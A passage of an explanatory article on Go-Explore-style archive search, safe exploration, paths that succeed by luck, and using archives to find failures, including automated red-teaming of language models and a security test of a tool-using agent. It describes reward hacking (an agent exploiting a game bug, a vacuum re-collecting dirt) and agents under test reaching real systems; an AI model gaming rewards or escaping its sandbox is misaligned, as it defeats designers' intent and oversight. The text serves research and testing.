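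The randomly scattered hazards in the 10,000-cell example are the worst case for all these methods. Finding that one cell is safe gives no evidence about its neighbours, so every untried cell has about a 1 per cent chance of being a hazard. An agent that must be 99.9 per cent certain a cell is safe could never enter a new one. An agent that requires only 98 per cent certainty would accept every cell and eventually enter all 100 hazards. Safe exploration works only where an agent can detect some sign of danger before entering a state, which is possible with slopes but not with hidden mines.

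A known safe policy can replace the smoothness assumption if the safety limit applies to average harm. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) study a reward-free agent, which explores to prepare for any later reward, that starts with a policy already satisfying the limit. They prove that respecting the limit throughout exploration increases the number of episodes by no more than a constant factor. But the limit applies to the expected harm per episode. If it allowed 0.01 accidents per episode, an agent could have 100 accidents in 10,000 episodes and still comply, so the guarantee is too weak for settings where a single accident is unacceptable.

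### An archive behind a safety check

Safe Stochastic Explorer takes its targets from a separate method, which Shinde and colleagues call an "unsafe exploration algorithm", and determines whether and how the agent can reach each one safely. An archive's selection rule could supply those targets. In their experiments, the targets came from a fixed goal and a simple measure of distance to it, so the results don't show how well an archive would work.

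Combining an archive with a safety check would require changing how the archive counts visits. If the program proposes a cell and the safety check rejects it, the agent never goes there. The cell's visit count stays low and its weight stays high, so the program keeps proposing it. Counting rejections as well as visits would reduce the weight. The program should still be able to propose the cell again later, because new measurements may show that it is safe.

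When the program can reload a simulator, the archive only needs to store a path to each state. For a physical robot, each entry would also need a current estimate of the robot's chance of getting back. A route home that was reliable last week may be blocked today, and every entry that depends on it would then have to be checked again.

### Exploring only in simulation

Yang and colleagues accept that an agent can learn a safe policy before it starts work if a highly accurate simulator or a very large set of recorded data exists. In a simulator, the agent can enter every hazard and learn what to avoid without causing real harm. But they argue that robotics and autonomous driving often lack both such a simulator and enough data, and that an agent trained in simulation still encounters unfamiliar situations when it continues to learn in the real world.

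An imperfect simulator can still prevent most accidents. In the 10,000-cell example, suppose the simulator includes 95 of the 100 hazards and omits five at random. A 20-cell path that avoids all the known hazards would enter an average of 20 × 5/9,905, or about 0.01, unknown hazards, compared with 0.2 hazards without the simulator. That is a twentieth of the harm, but over 1,000 different routes the agent would still enter about ten hazards.

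That estimate assumes that the omissions don't affect the route. But a planner looks for the shortest route, so if the simulator leaves out a hazard such as a lake, the best simulated route may go straight through it. The more thoroughly an agent searches the simulator, the more likely it is to find such errors.

Even a small difference between the training and test environments can make an agent fail. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, to cross a bridge over a lake of lava, then tested them with the bridge one cell higher or lower. An agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. On the new layout, A2C averaged −78.5 and Rainbow averaged −72.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. This was a hard test because the agents had trained on a single layout. Training on many layouts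 would probably help, as long as the designers varied the features that differ in reality.

Simulation also protects the outside world only if the agent's actions can't affect anything outside it. An agent with a narrow task may never use a stray network connection, but an explorer that systematically tries every available action will, even if only 1 action in 1,000 reaches a real server. In July 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems, though they were not archive-based explorers.

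The agent would receive a penalty for using such a connection only after it had used it, so it is safer to remove the connection before the search begins. If a designer intends to let an agent try every available action, checking what those actions can affect is part of building the simulator.

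## When the best stored path succeeded only by luck

Even when a search is harmless because it runs in a sealed simulator, the path it finds may not be safe to use. The program saves the agent's progress whenever the agent gets past an obstacle, whether the agent did something it could repeat or the obstacle just happened to be out of the way. A path that depended on luck at many points may almost never work again.

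### Crossing a busy highway

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in the supplement to their 2021 paper. A robot has to cross a highway. Traffic is always heavy, but the cars' positions, speeds and reactions differ in every episode, so no policy can reliably cross the road directly. An overpass some distance away is safe but makes the trip longer.

A program that restores saved states will probably find a way straight across the road. When the robot reaches the line between two lanes, the program can keep trying random actions from that saved state until some sequence gets the robot over the next lane. It then saves the new state, including the cars, and continues from there. Once the robot has reached the far side, the program keeps the direct path rather than the one over the overpass, whichever it found first, because the direct path is shorter.

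Suppose the highway has five lanes and each attempt at a lane succeeds with probability 0.1. As in the five-obstacle example, a program that always resumes at the furthest point it has reached needs 50 attempts on average to cross. But a policy has to cross all five lanes without resuming, in traffic it hasn't seen before. If no skill improves its chances, it succeeds with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 attempts on average.

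| Chance of crossing one lane | Attempts the search needs | Success rate of a policy on the same route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 5.1 | 95% |

From the last row to the first, the search effort rises tenfold while the success rate falls by a factor of about 95,000. Because the search saves its progress, the attempts needed for each step add up instead of the probabilities multiplying, so it finds a nearly impossible route almost as easily as a safe one. An agent that started over after every failure would probably find the overpass first.

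In Montezuma's Revenge, a random jump over a rolling skull succeeds by luck the first time, but a policy can learn the timing. In the highway example, success depends on the traffic, so there is no skill to learn. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a purer example in 2019 from poker, where no sequence of actions reliably gives a player two aces. A two-card hand contains two aces once in 221 deals on average, but a program that saves such a deal can start every attempt with it. The researchers left open whether Go-Explore helps with problems of this kind.

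### Training on a lucky path

Robustification, the later training under randomness, would expose the worst of these paths. It starts the robot just before the last lane, where 10 per cent of attempts succeed, barely enough for the program to move the starting point back. The robot then has two lanes to cross, only 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and training stalls. The stall wastes computing time, but it is at least easy to notice.

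A moderately lucky path is harder to detect. If the robot crosses each lane with probability 0.9, it completes the whole route 59 per cent of the time, well above the 10 per cent threshold. The start therefore moves all the way back, even though the robot fails in 41 per cent of its attempts at the route. Only a separate test of the finished policy, like the one for the robot arm, would reveal this failure rate.

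The robot is also unlikely to switch to the overpass during this training. The algorithm allows a better route in principle, but Ecoffet and colleagues count an attempt as unsuccessful if the agent falls too far behind the stored path, by 50 frames in the Atari games or 10 with the robot arm. If the direct crossing takes 30 frames and the overpass takes 300, the detour exceeds both limits. Using ten paths from separate searches would protect against a fluke in one of them, but it wouldn't help here because all ten searches would select the direct crossing.

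These conclusions follow from the published settings, and no one has run the highway as an experiment. Ecoffet and colleagues report that unrepeatable luck was not a major obstacle in their own tests. Those tests were mild in this respect, because sticky actions only imitate a player who presses a button slightly late, and the games were designed for people, who do that anyway. In the published version of the paper, Ecoffet and colleagues write that a stored path is useful only if an agent that follows it closely still gets a high score when there is randomness. Atari games with sticky actions mostly meet this condition, but the highway doesn't.

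### When a high score is misleading

The bad path on the highway wins because it is shorter, but a bad path can also win because of its score, as in a case Irpan described. An archer can shoot at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wider one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny bullseye is the better choice. In strong, unpredictable wind, the archer might hit the tiny one 20 per cent of the time and the wider one 90 per cent. At these illustrative rates, the tiny bullseye is worth an average of 100 × 0.2 = 20 points per shot and the wider one 50 × 0.9 = 45. The tiny one is worth choosing only if the archer can hit it more than 45 per cent of the time.

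A path found without wind ends with a hit on the tiny bullseye, and Irpan warned that robustification could then force the agent to attempt an impossible shot. The success threshold makes this worse because an attempt succeeds only if it scores at least the stored path's 100 points. An archer who keeps aiming at the tiny bullseye succeeds 20 per cent of the time, so the starting point moves back along the path. Aiming at the wider bullseye scores more than twice as much on average but never reaches 100, so training doesn't advance if the archer learns to do that instead.

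Random rewards cause a similar error, because the archive records the highest score instead of the average. Suppose a machine gives 10 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1 point per use. If the agent tries it from a saved state 50 times with fresh randomness, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting the 10 points at least once. The archive then stores that path with a score of 10 and ranks it above one that earns 5 points every time. Ecoffet and colleagues did not test random rewards.

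A stored score can also mislead when there is no randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in the Atari game Skiing, the highest-scoring state in the archive may lead inevitably to losses. The average human finishes the game with −4,336 points, whereas an agent that has not yet moved has 0, so a program that picked the best score in its archive could return an empty path. To avoid this, they compared only paths that reached the end of the game.

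Even if the final path is chosen by its final score, the replacement rule still compares scores so far during the search. Suppose a robot can reach a corridor with 10 points after setting off an alarm that will later reduce its score by 50, or with 5 points and no alarm. Unless the cells record the alarm, the archive keeps the first state, and a robot continuing from there ends up at −40 if it earns nothing more. Waiting for the final score doesn't help with tasks that have no natural end, or with losses that arrive after the time limit.

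### Checking that a path can be repeated

Ecoffet and colleagues propose three ways to avoid selecting paths that succeeded only by luck. One is to explore in the random environment from the start and return to stored states with a trained policy. The robot then faces new traffic on every trip, and a direct crossing requires getting through all five lanes in a single episode, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The archive no longer makes the direct crossing easy to find, so the robot is much more likely to learn the route over the overpass.

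A long training run could still include some lucky crossings. Policy-based Go-Explore used 12 billion frames in Montezuma's Revenge. If the robot trained for that many frames, with 1,000 frames per episode and one attempt to cross in each episode, it would get across about 120 times, and the first success would be enough to overwrite the safe path. Self-imitation could make this worse by training the policy to copy those crossings.

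The second proposal addresses this by changing when the program replaces a stored path. The program records how often the policy succeeds in returning to each cell, and it replaces the stored path with a shorter one only after the policy can follow the shorter one reliably. For random rewards, the program could record the average reward instead of the best. Neither Montezuma's Revenge nor Pitfall required these checks, so Ecoffet and colleagues left the details and testing to future research.

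Such a check would take far more steps for good paths than for bad ones. The highway route would almost certainly fail its first test. But to be 95 per cent confident that a path works at least 99 per cent of the time, the program needs about 300 returns in a row without a failure. For 10,000 cells, with 1,000 steps per return, that is 3 billion steps. In an Atari game, where the agent acts on every fourth frame, this is 12 billion frames, as many as the entire run in Montezuma's Revenge. A designer could avoid most of these steps by testing only the paths that are candidates for the final policy.

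The policy also needs time to learn a new path, so a low success rate at first doesn't prove that the path depends on luck. The program would have to keep using the old path while the policy trains on the new one, and drop the new path if its success rate stays low after some number of attempts. If the program drops paths too early, it loses difficult shortcuts that the policy could have learned.

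The third proposal keeps the speed of restoring saved states. The program runs the whole search many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random events, and uses the results to estimate which paths are reliable. Two paths count as the same solution if they pass through the same cells in the same order. Ecoffet and colleagues leave the exact method of estimating reliability open, but the choice matters. Counting how many searches found each solution would only measure how easy a route is to find with saved states. The highway crossing would be rated reliable, because every search would get across in about 50 attempts through the same cells.

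Testing each stored list of actions in new traffic would correctly reject the highway crossing. But the same kind of test would also reject many good paths in Montezuma's Revenge that a policy could learn to follow. Distinguishing luck from a skill the agent hasn't learned yet requires training a policy on the path, the computationally demanding step that saved states were supposed to postpone.

### Sparse rewards and shortcuts

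A path can also be repeatable and still not be what the designer wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues give the risk of such reward hacking as one reason to use sparse rewards. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to a refrigerator may not go around a pet in its way. A dense reward for putting a cup in a cupboard would have to score every movement towards the cup, then grasping it and opening the door. The robot could collect any of these rewards without finishing the task. Because archive-based exploration can find rare rewards, the designer can leave out the intermediate rewards and reward only the finished task.

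This removes one source of reward hacking, but a sparse reward also doesn't specify how the agent should reach the goal. A robot that drives through a wall or runs over a pet on its way to the coffee machine still earns the full reward. When two paths have equal scores, the archive keeps the shorter one, so it favours these harmful routes when they are shorter. A dense reward could include a penalty for damage, but the agent might then stop exploring.

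Wide search also makes the agent more likely to find a loophole if there is one. The archive treats a rare bug the same way as a rare reward, so it helps the agent find both faster.

### Bugs that the search found

In Montezuma's Revenge, each level ends in a treasure room, where the player can collect gems worth 1,000 points each before the game moves on to the next level. If the player performs a particular sequence of actions, a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse" lets them stay there indefinitely while new gems keep appearing. In Ecoffet and colleagues' 2019 experiments with cells made from shrunken frames, the highest-scoring path exploited this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level.

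This game has sparse rewards, so the result shows that sparse rewards don't prevent reward hacking. It doesn't show how much the archive increased reward hacking, because there was no comparable run without an archive. Other algorithms seldom reached the treasure room, and the best of them completed the first level in only 10 per cent of its runs.

Before robustification, Ecoffet and colleagues removed every path that used the bug. That worked because they had noticed the bug and could recognise it in a recorded path. A reliability check would not have been a substitute, because it tests only whether an agent can repeat a path. A path that uses the bug passes if a policy can learn the sequence that triggers it.

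The search also revealed faults in the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that connects learning programs to Atari games. When the score in Montezuma's Revenge passed 1 million, the counter rolled over and the software reported a loss of 1 million points. An agent trained on that signal would have learned to stop short of the limit. Ecoffet and colleagues fixed the fault, which no earlier algorithm had scored high enough to trigger. Another bug stopped agents with no lives left from finishing a level.

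Researchers in evolutionary computation, the field from which the archive comes, have had many similar surprises. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs subverted their intentions or exposed bugs they did not know about. The accounts show that this happens in many different systems, but they can't show how often, because the collection leaves out uneventful experiments. They also don't isolate the effect of an archive.

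### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, three of the creators of Go-Explore, treat the problem more generally in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). The paper describes a basic tension between creativity and control in open-ended search, which keeps producing new and varied results instead of optimising one stated objective. Such a search is useful because it finds things its designer didn't think of, but for the same reason the designer can't rule out all the bad results in advance.

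They distinguish three levels at which a search can depart from what its designer wants:

- **The ideal objective** is what the designer has in mind, including that nobody gets hurt.
- **The explicit incentives** are what the program actually selects for.
- **The agent incentives** are what a trained agent ends up pursuing, which can differ from both.

In the highway example, the ideal objective is to get across safely every time. Go-Explore's explicit incentives are new cells, higher scores and shorter paths, none of which measures safety or repeatability. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the same mismatch between objective and incentives with a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt. It might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly.

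They expect the gap to be harder to close in open-ended search, because the designer sets the incentives of a whole system and influences the results only indirectly. Go-Explore is only partly open-ended. It explores broadly but uses a fixed score to choose which path to return, so the designer keeps more control than in a system whose objectives change as it runs. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), a position paper, argues that in such systems, guidance that worked early in a search may stop working later, so designers have to keep updating it. The treasure-room filter has a similar weakness even with a fixed score, because it blocks only one bug, and a longer search may find another.

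Ecoffet and colleagues made few confident recommendations in 2020, but they suggested experiments. In one, called Selective Discovery, the program receives lists of desirable and undesirable kinds of solution. It has to find good examples of the desirable kinds without ever discovering a high-scoring example of an undesirable one. A simpler version asks a novelty search to find as many new policies as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. The experiment would use MAP-Elites, so it would measure how well the choice of archive entries can steer a search away from harm. Because someone has to list the undesirable solutions first, it would not measure protection against unknown loopholes.

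They also thought that many near-term risks would come from behaviour that works in simulation and fails in reality. To study this without building robots, they suggested training agents in a rough simulator and testing them in a more accurate one, or in a copy with different physical constants. A path that depends on a programming error in the first simulator would probably fail in the second, and so would a highway crossing if the second had different traffic. The vacuum cleaner's trick would still work, because a punctured bag leaks dirt in any accurate simulator.

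## Using an archive to search for failures

A designer who wants a good player has to exclude the bug in Montezuma's Revenge from the results, but a tester looking for faults would report it as a finding. When the aim is to learn what can go wrong, harmful states become the target, and the broad coverage that wastes effort on a narrow task becomes useful. In a sealed simulator, a disaster does no outside harm, and the tester can reload and continue.

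A result that depends on luck can also matter more in a search for failures than in a search for solutions. A crash that happens once in 100,000 trips is worth knowing about if the cars will make millions of trips, whereas a route across the highway that works once in 100,000 attempts is useless as a route.

### One failure, the likeliest failure or a map

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review ways to test a system, such as a car's driving software, without looking inside it. The tester controls the disturbances, for instance sensor errors or the behaviour of other road users, and looks for a sequence of them that makes the system break a stated safety rule. They distinguish three tasks:

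- **Falsification** looks for any sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability.
- **Failure probability estimation** works out how often the system will fail in use.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave others unexplored. An archive can instead produce a map of different failures.

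Suppose a car can hit a pedestrian because of sun glare (1 trip in 10,000), because the pedestrian turns back (1 in 50,000), or because of a sensor fault (1 in 1,000,000).

| Task | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Any one of the three |
| Most-likely failure | Sun glare |
| Failure probability | About 1 trip in 8,300 ends in a collision |
| Map of failures | All three, if the search finds them, but not how common each is |

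Fixing the glare would remove 83 per cent of the risk in this example, and a tester with only the second result wouldn't know that anything was left to fix.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure of a system. The agent controls the system's environment and tries to make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies archive-based exploration to a simulated car that approaches a crossing at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian steps into the road. A collision counts as a failure. At each step, the agent chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions.

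The agent pays a large penalty if the run ends without a collision, and a smaller one at each step where it chooses an unusual disturbance. This reward is deceptive because a mature driving system crashes only after a series of unusual disturbances, so the step penalties steer the agent away from crashes. Earlier work added a hint by making the final penalty smaller the closer the pedestrian ended up to the car. Koren and Kochenderfer wanted to avoid such hints, which can be difficult to devise for other systems.

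Each cell consists of the step number and the rounded value of the latest disturbance. The program therefore doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, and it returns to a cell by replaying the recorded disturbances. However, this grouping is crude because two runs can share a cell even if the pedestrian is standing in different places.

The study compared Go-Explore with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances, and with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose them. Each method had 100 rounds of search.

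| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint about distance | Yes | No | No |
| Steps per run | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Found the likeliest failure of the three | Found none | Found none |
| Tree search | Found failures | Found likelier failures than Go-Explore | Found none |
| Go-Explore | Found failures, but did worst | Found failures | Found failures |

The medium and hard settings divide the same five seconds of traffic into 50 and 100 steps, respectively, so the hard setting tests how well a method handles a longer sequence of choices, not whether it can find a new kind of accident. Go-Explore's success in the hard setting is consistent with its record in games with rare rewards. But the experiment covers a single road scene, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the results can't show how often the methods would rank in the same order.

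Koren and Kochenderfer then applied the backward algorithm to every crash the three methods had found. In Go-Explore, this stage turns a lucky path into a reliable policy. A crash doesn't have to be reliable, so here the algorithm searches similar sequences for a more likely crash. This improved the results of all three methods, but in the easy setting, Go-Explore with this stage still did worse than deep reinforcement learning without it. The archive was most useful for finding a first failure without a hint, and less useful for finding the most likely failure.

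### Holes in a game world

Game studios have to check that players can reach all the intended places and no others. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) uses an archive to automate this check. The program stores each position an agent reaches that is more than a metre from all those already stored. Sixteen agents explore at once with random actions, and every 128 steps the program moves them to stored positions.

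Many games already contain a navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces on which computer-controlled characters can walk. Lu and colleagues compared the archive with this mesh. If an agent reached a place more than three metres from the mesh, the level may have a hole. If no agent reached a point on the mesh, something may be blocking the way.

The program was tested on three maps, with four runs each. On the smallest, about 100 metres square, it consistently found both planted bugs. It covered the largest map, 1.5 kilometres square, in ten hours on one machine, and found places where an agent could escape the intended area. Agents driven by a novelty bonus made little progress on the two larger maps. When they could also restart from stored positions, they did better at first than agents taking random actions, but fell behind later.

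The rule for choosing restart positions affected what the search found. On the largest map, restarting near unreached points of the mesh covered the mesh fastest, but restarting from rarely visited places discovered far more distinct positions. The mesh records where the designers expected players to go, so a search that follows it closely is a poor way to find places they didn't expect players to reach.

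Two planted bugs are too few to estimate how many real bugs the program would miss. It also detects only one kind of fault, in which an agent is somewhere it shouldn't be or can't reach somewhere it should.

### A security test with unstable results

In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) adapted Go-Explore to look for security failures in a language-model agent that could use files, email and the web. The agent ran on a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, so the failure counts are a poor guide to current agents and are more useful as evidence about the search method.

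The study covers 28 runs. It counts every alarm from an automatic detector as a "finding", but counts a "verified attack" only when the record shows that untrusted text caused a dangerous action. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the findings were false alarms.

Grouping was a problem from the start. An agent that refuses a request uses no tools, so if cells record only the tools used, nearly all refused requests fall into one cell. The team compared such cells with finer ones that also recorded the tools' inputs and outputs and the latest messages. Each version had five runs of 90 seconds with different random seeds:

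| What the cells record | Findings in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the tools used | 2, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| Tools, inputs, outputs and messages | 16, 0, 1, 4, 2 | 4.6 |

The finer cells look better only because of one run with 16 findings. Without that run, their average falls to 1.75. Bhatt and colleagues reasonably conclude that the seed mattered more than the grouping.

The paper's result on rewards has the same weakness. With the finer cells, adding a reward for signs of a successful attack cut the findings from 16 to 1. But this compares only two runs, both with the seed that had produced the exceptional 16. The other four seeds gave between 0 and 4 findings without any added reward, so a result of 1 is not unusual. In another single-seed comparison, the added reward raised the findings from 2 to 18, none of them verified. These runs are not enough to support the paper's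 general advice against such rewards.

Most of the other comparisons also rest on one seed, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Its figures for manual testing and other alternatives are typical values from the literature, not measurements. The text reports 13 verified attacks, but the rows of the results table add up to 17.

A separate experiment ran up to 100 agents with different seeds. The number of attacks rose from 10 to 54, but the number of attack types stopped growing at four, with about 20 agents. Further searching mostly produced more examples of failures the testers already knew about, which a tester who reported only the total could have mistaken for steady progress.

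### A grid of risks and styles

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, automated it for language models with MAP-Elites, the grid-based method from which Go-Explore developed. Their archive stores prompts instead of states, so it needs no return step. Ten categories of risk and ten styles of request give a grid of 100 cells, which the program fills by repeating four steps:

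1. It draws a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell to aim for, preferring cells where the search has had little success.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style.
3. The model under test answers.
4. A judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt that led to the less safe answer keeps the cell.

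A prompt that works in one cell can become the starting point for another cell. Samvelyan and colleagues found that the search did worse without this reuse. After 2,000 rounds with reuse, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B.

A full grid can still contain little variety, so the program discards rewritten prompts that are too similar to the originals. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99 per cent, but the archive became much more repetitive because the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. The number of successes recorded also depends on the judge. In a separate test on cybersecurity, an automatic evaluator classed every prompt in the archives as successful, while human experts judged 80 to 94 per cent successful, depending on the model.

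Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. When they repeated the whole search on the retrained model, the rate reached 39 per cent. The held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, so they measured how well the training had fixed that model's weaknesses. Finding the weaknesses that remained required a new search. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) studies the reverse problem, whether a fixed set of tests can detect that the system has changed.

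Later work changed what a cell contains and what researchers measure:

- *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that passes a quality threshold, so a second way to fail doesn't overwrite the first.
- *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) defines its cells by an attack's actual risk category and style. In Rainbow Teaming, a prompt belongs to the cell that the program was aiming for, whether or not the rewriting succeeded.
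- *T-MAP* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, has an archive of 64 cells. It cautions that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, and therefore also measures how much the attacks differ in actions, wording and meaning.
- *EvoFlint* (2026) stores strategies for whole conversations and had 39 of them after five generations. It relied on one judge model, and the search stopped because of its budget, not because it had run out of discoveries.
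- *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) varies named strategies instead of wording. This makes the search space smaller but easier for people to read.

### What an empty cell proves

A filled cell in a failure archive means the search found at least one failure, provided the judge was right. A cell may be empty because the search never tried anything there, because it tried but missed an input that would have caused a failure, or because no input fits the cell's description. Kinds of failure that the designers left out of the grid have no cell at all, so they don't show up even as gaps.

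Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, provide a useful check because they ran several search methods on the same grid of 625 cells, with 15,000 queries each. They count a cell as filled if the search stored any prompt there, and as a failure if two judge models together gave the response a harm score above 0.5. These are three of the results for the model GPT-OSS-20B:

| Method | Cells filled | Cells with a failure |
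|---|---|---|
| Archive search (MAP-Elites) | 227 | 146 |
| PAIR, in which a language model refines its attempts | 395 | 73 |
| GCG, which optimises a string added to the prompt | 217 | 0 |

PAIR filled 168 more cells than the archive search, so at least 168 of the cells the archive search left empty could be filled. A tester using only GCG would have reported no failures, although the archive search found them in 146 cells.

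For GPT-5-Mini, the archive search filled 452 cells and found no failures. Three other methods also found none, which is stronger evidence of safety than one search alone would provide. This evidence still applies only to the grid and judges used in the study, and to single messages, because the study didn't test longer conversations.

Even a nearly full grid provides little information about the worst case. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) searched for failures in models that score each step of reasoning. They distinguish three kinds of coverage: the share of cells the search has tried, the share in which it has found a failure, and the share for which someone has established an upper limit on how bad a failure can be. A search alone can't establish that upper limit. The worst failure it has found in a cell is only a lower limit, because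 the cell may contain a worse one.

They demonstrated the gap on an artificial grid of 576 cells in which they knew every severity, up to a maximum of 1. Whenever the search reached a cell, they "repaired" it by setting its severity to 0.017. With 96 per cent of the cells repaired, the worst remaining cell still had a severity of 0.62. The average severity could be no more than

0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.62 ≈ 0.04,

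so coverage did limit the average. But between 55 and 82 per cent coverage, the worst cell didn't change at all. Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula based on the covered share alone can guarantee a lower worst case.

Guaranteeing a limit on how severe failures can be requires an assumption about smoothness, as safe exploration does. Suppose severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, every tested example has a severity of at most ε, and every possible failure lies within distance r of a tested example. Then the worst case is at most ε + L·r. If ε = 0.02, L = 1 and r = 0.3, the limit is 0.32. An engineer may be able to justify a value of L for a physical quantity such as braking distance, but doing so is much harder for text, where one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

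New cells can become rare because a search is stuck, as happened when Go-Explore used coarse cells in Pitfall. Corso and colleagues describe a rule that ends testing when coverage grows too slowly. A tester using such a rule on that search would have stopped with more than 90 per cent of the rooms unseen.

An archive search that finds no failures also does not give a failure rate. If a car completes 3,000 randomly chosen trips without a crash, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it crashes on fewer than about 1 trip in 1,000. An archive search of 3,000 trips does not support that estimate, because it does not sample conditions as often as they occur on the road.

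### Learning caution from simulated disasters

The Go-Explore paper suggested searching for catastrophes in simulation so that an agent can learn caution from them before it acts in the real world. An archive would suit this well because it stores each catastrophe along with the path that led to it. Training could start a few steps before the catastrophe, while the agent can still avoid it.

Experiments with language models support part of the idea. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, training on the failures the search found cut the success rate of a new search from 92 to 39 per cent, though many weaknesses remained. Shihab and Afrin retrained a scoring model on the failures in their archive, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 14.8 per cent to between 3.7 and 7.4 per cent. They attribute the gain to training on failures, not to the archive's diversity. If that holds elsewhere, a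 simpler search that finds enough failures might improve robustness as much.

Both experiments tested the retrained model in the same setting as the search, so they don't show whether caution learned in a simulator carries over to reality. An agent could learn to avoid disasters that only a programming error makes possible, and it would learn nothing about hazards the simulator omits. It could also become too cautious to be useful, like the Pitfall agents that stood still to avoid losing points. Samvelyan and colleagues saw a very mild version of this when their model's helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513, which they attributed to training only on adversarial prompts.

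A direct test would need three agents with the same basic training. One would get no disasters to learn from, another would get disasters from an archive, and the third would get an equal number from random search. Researchers could then compare the agents' accident rates and success at the task in a second, more accurate simulator. If the agent trained on the archive's disasters had fewer accidents than the one trained on random disasters and performed the task as well, the archive's wider coverage would have been worth the effort.
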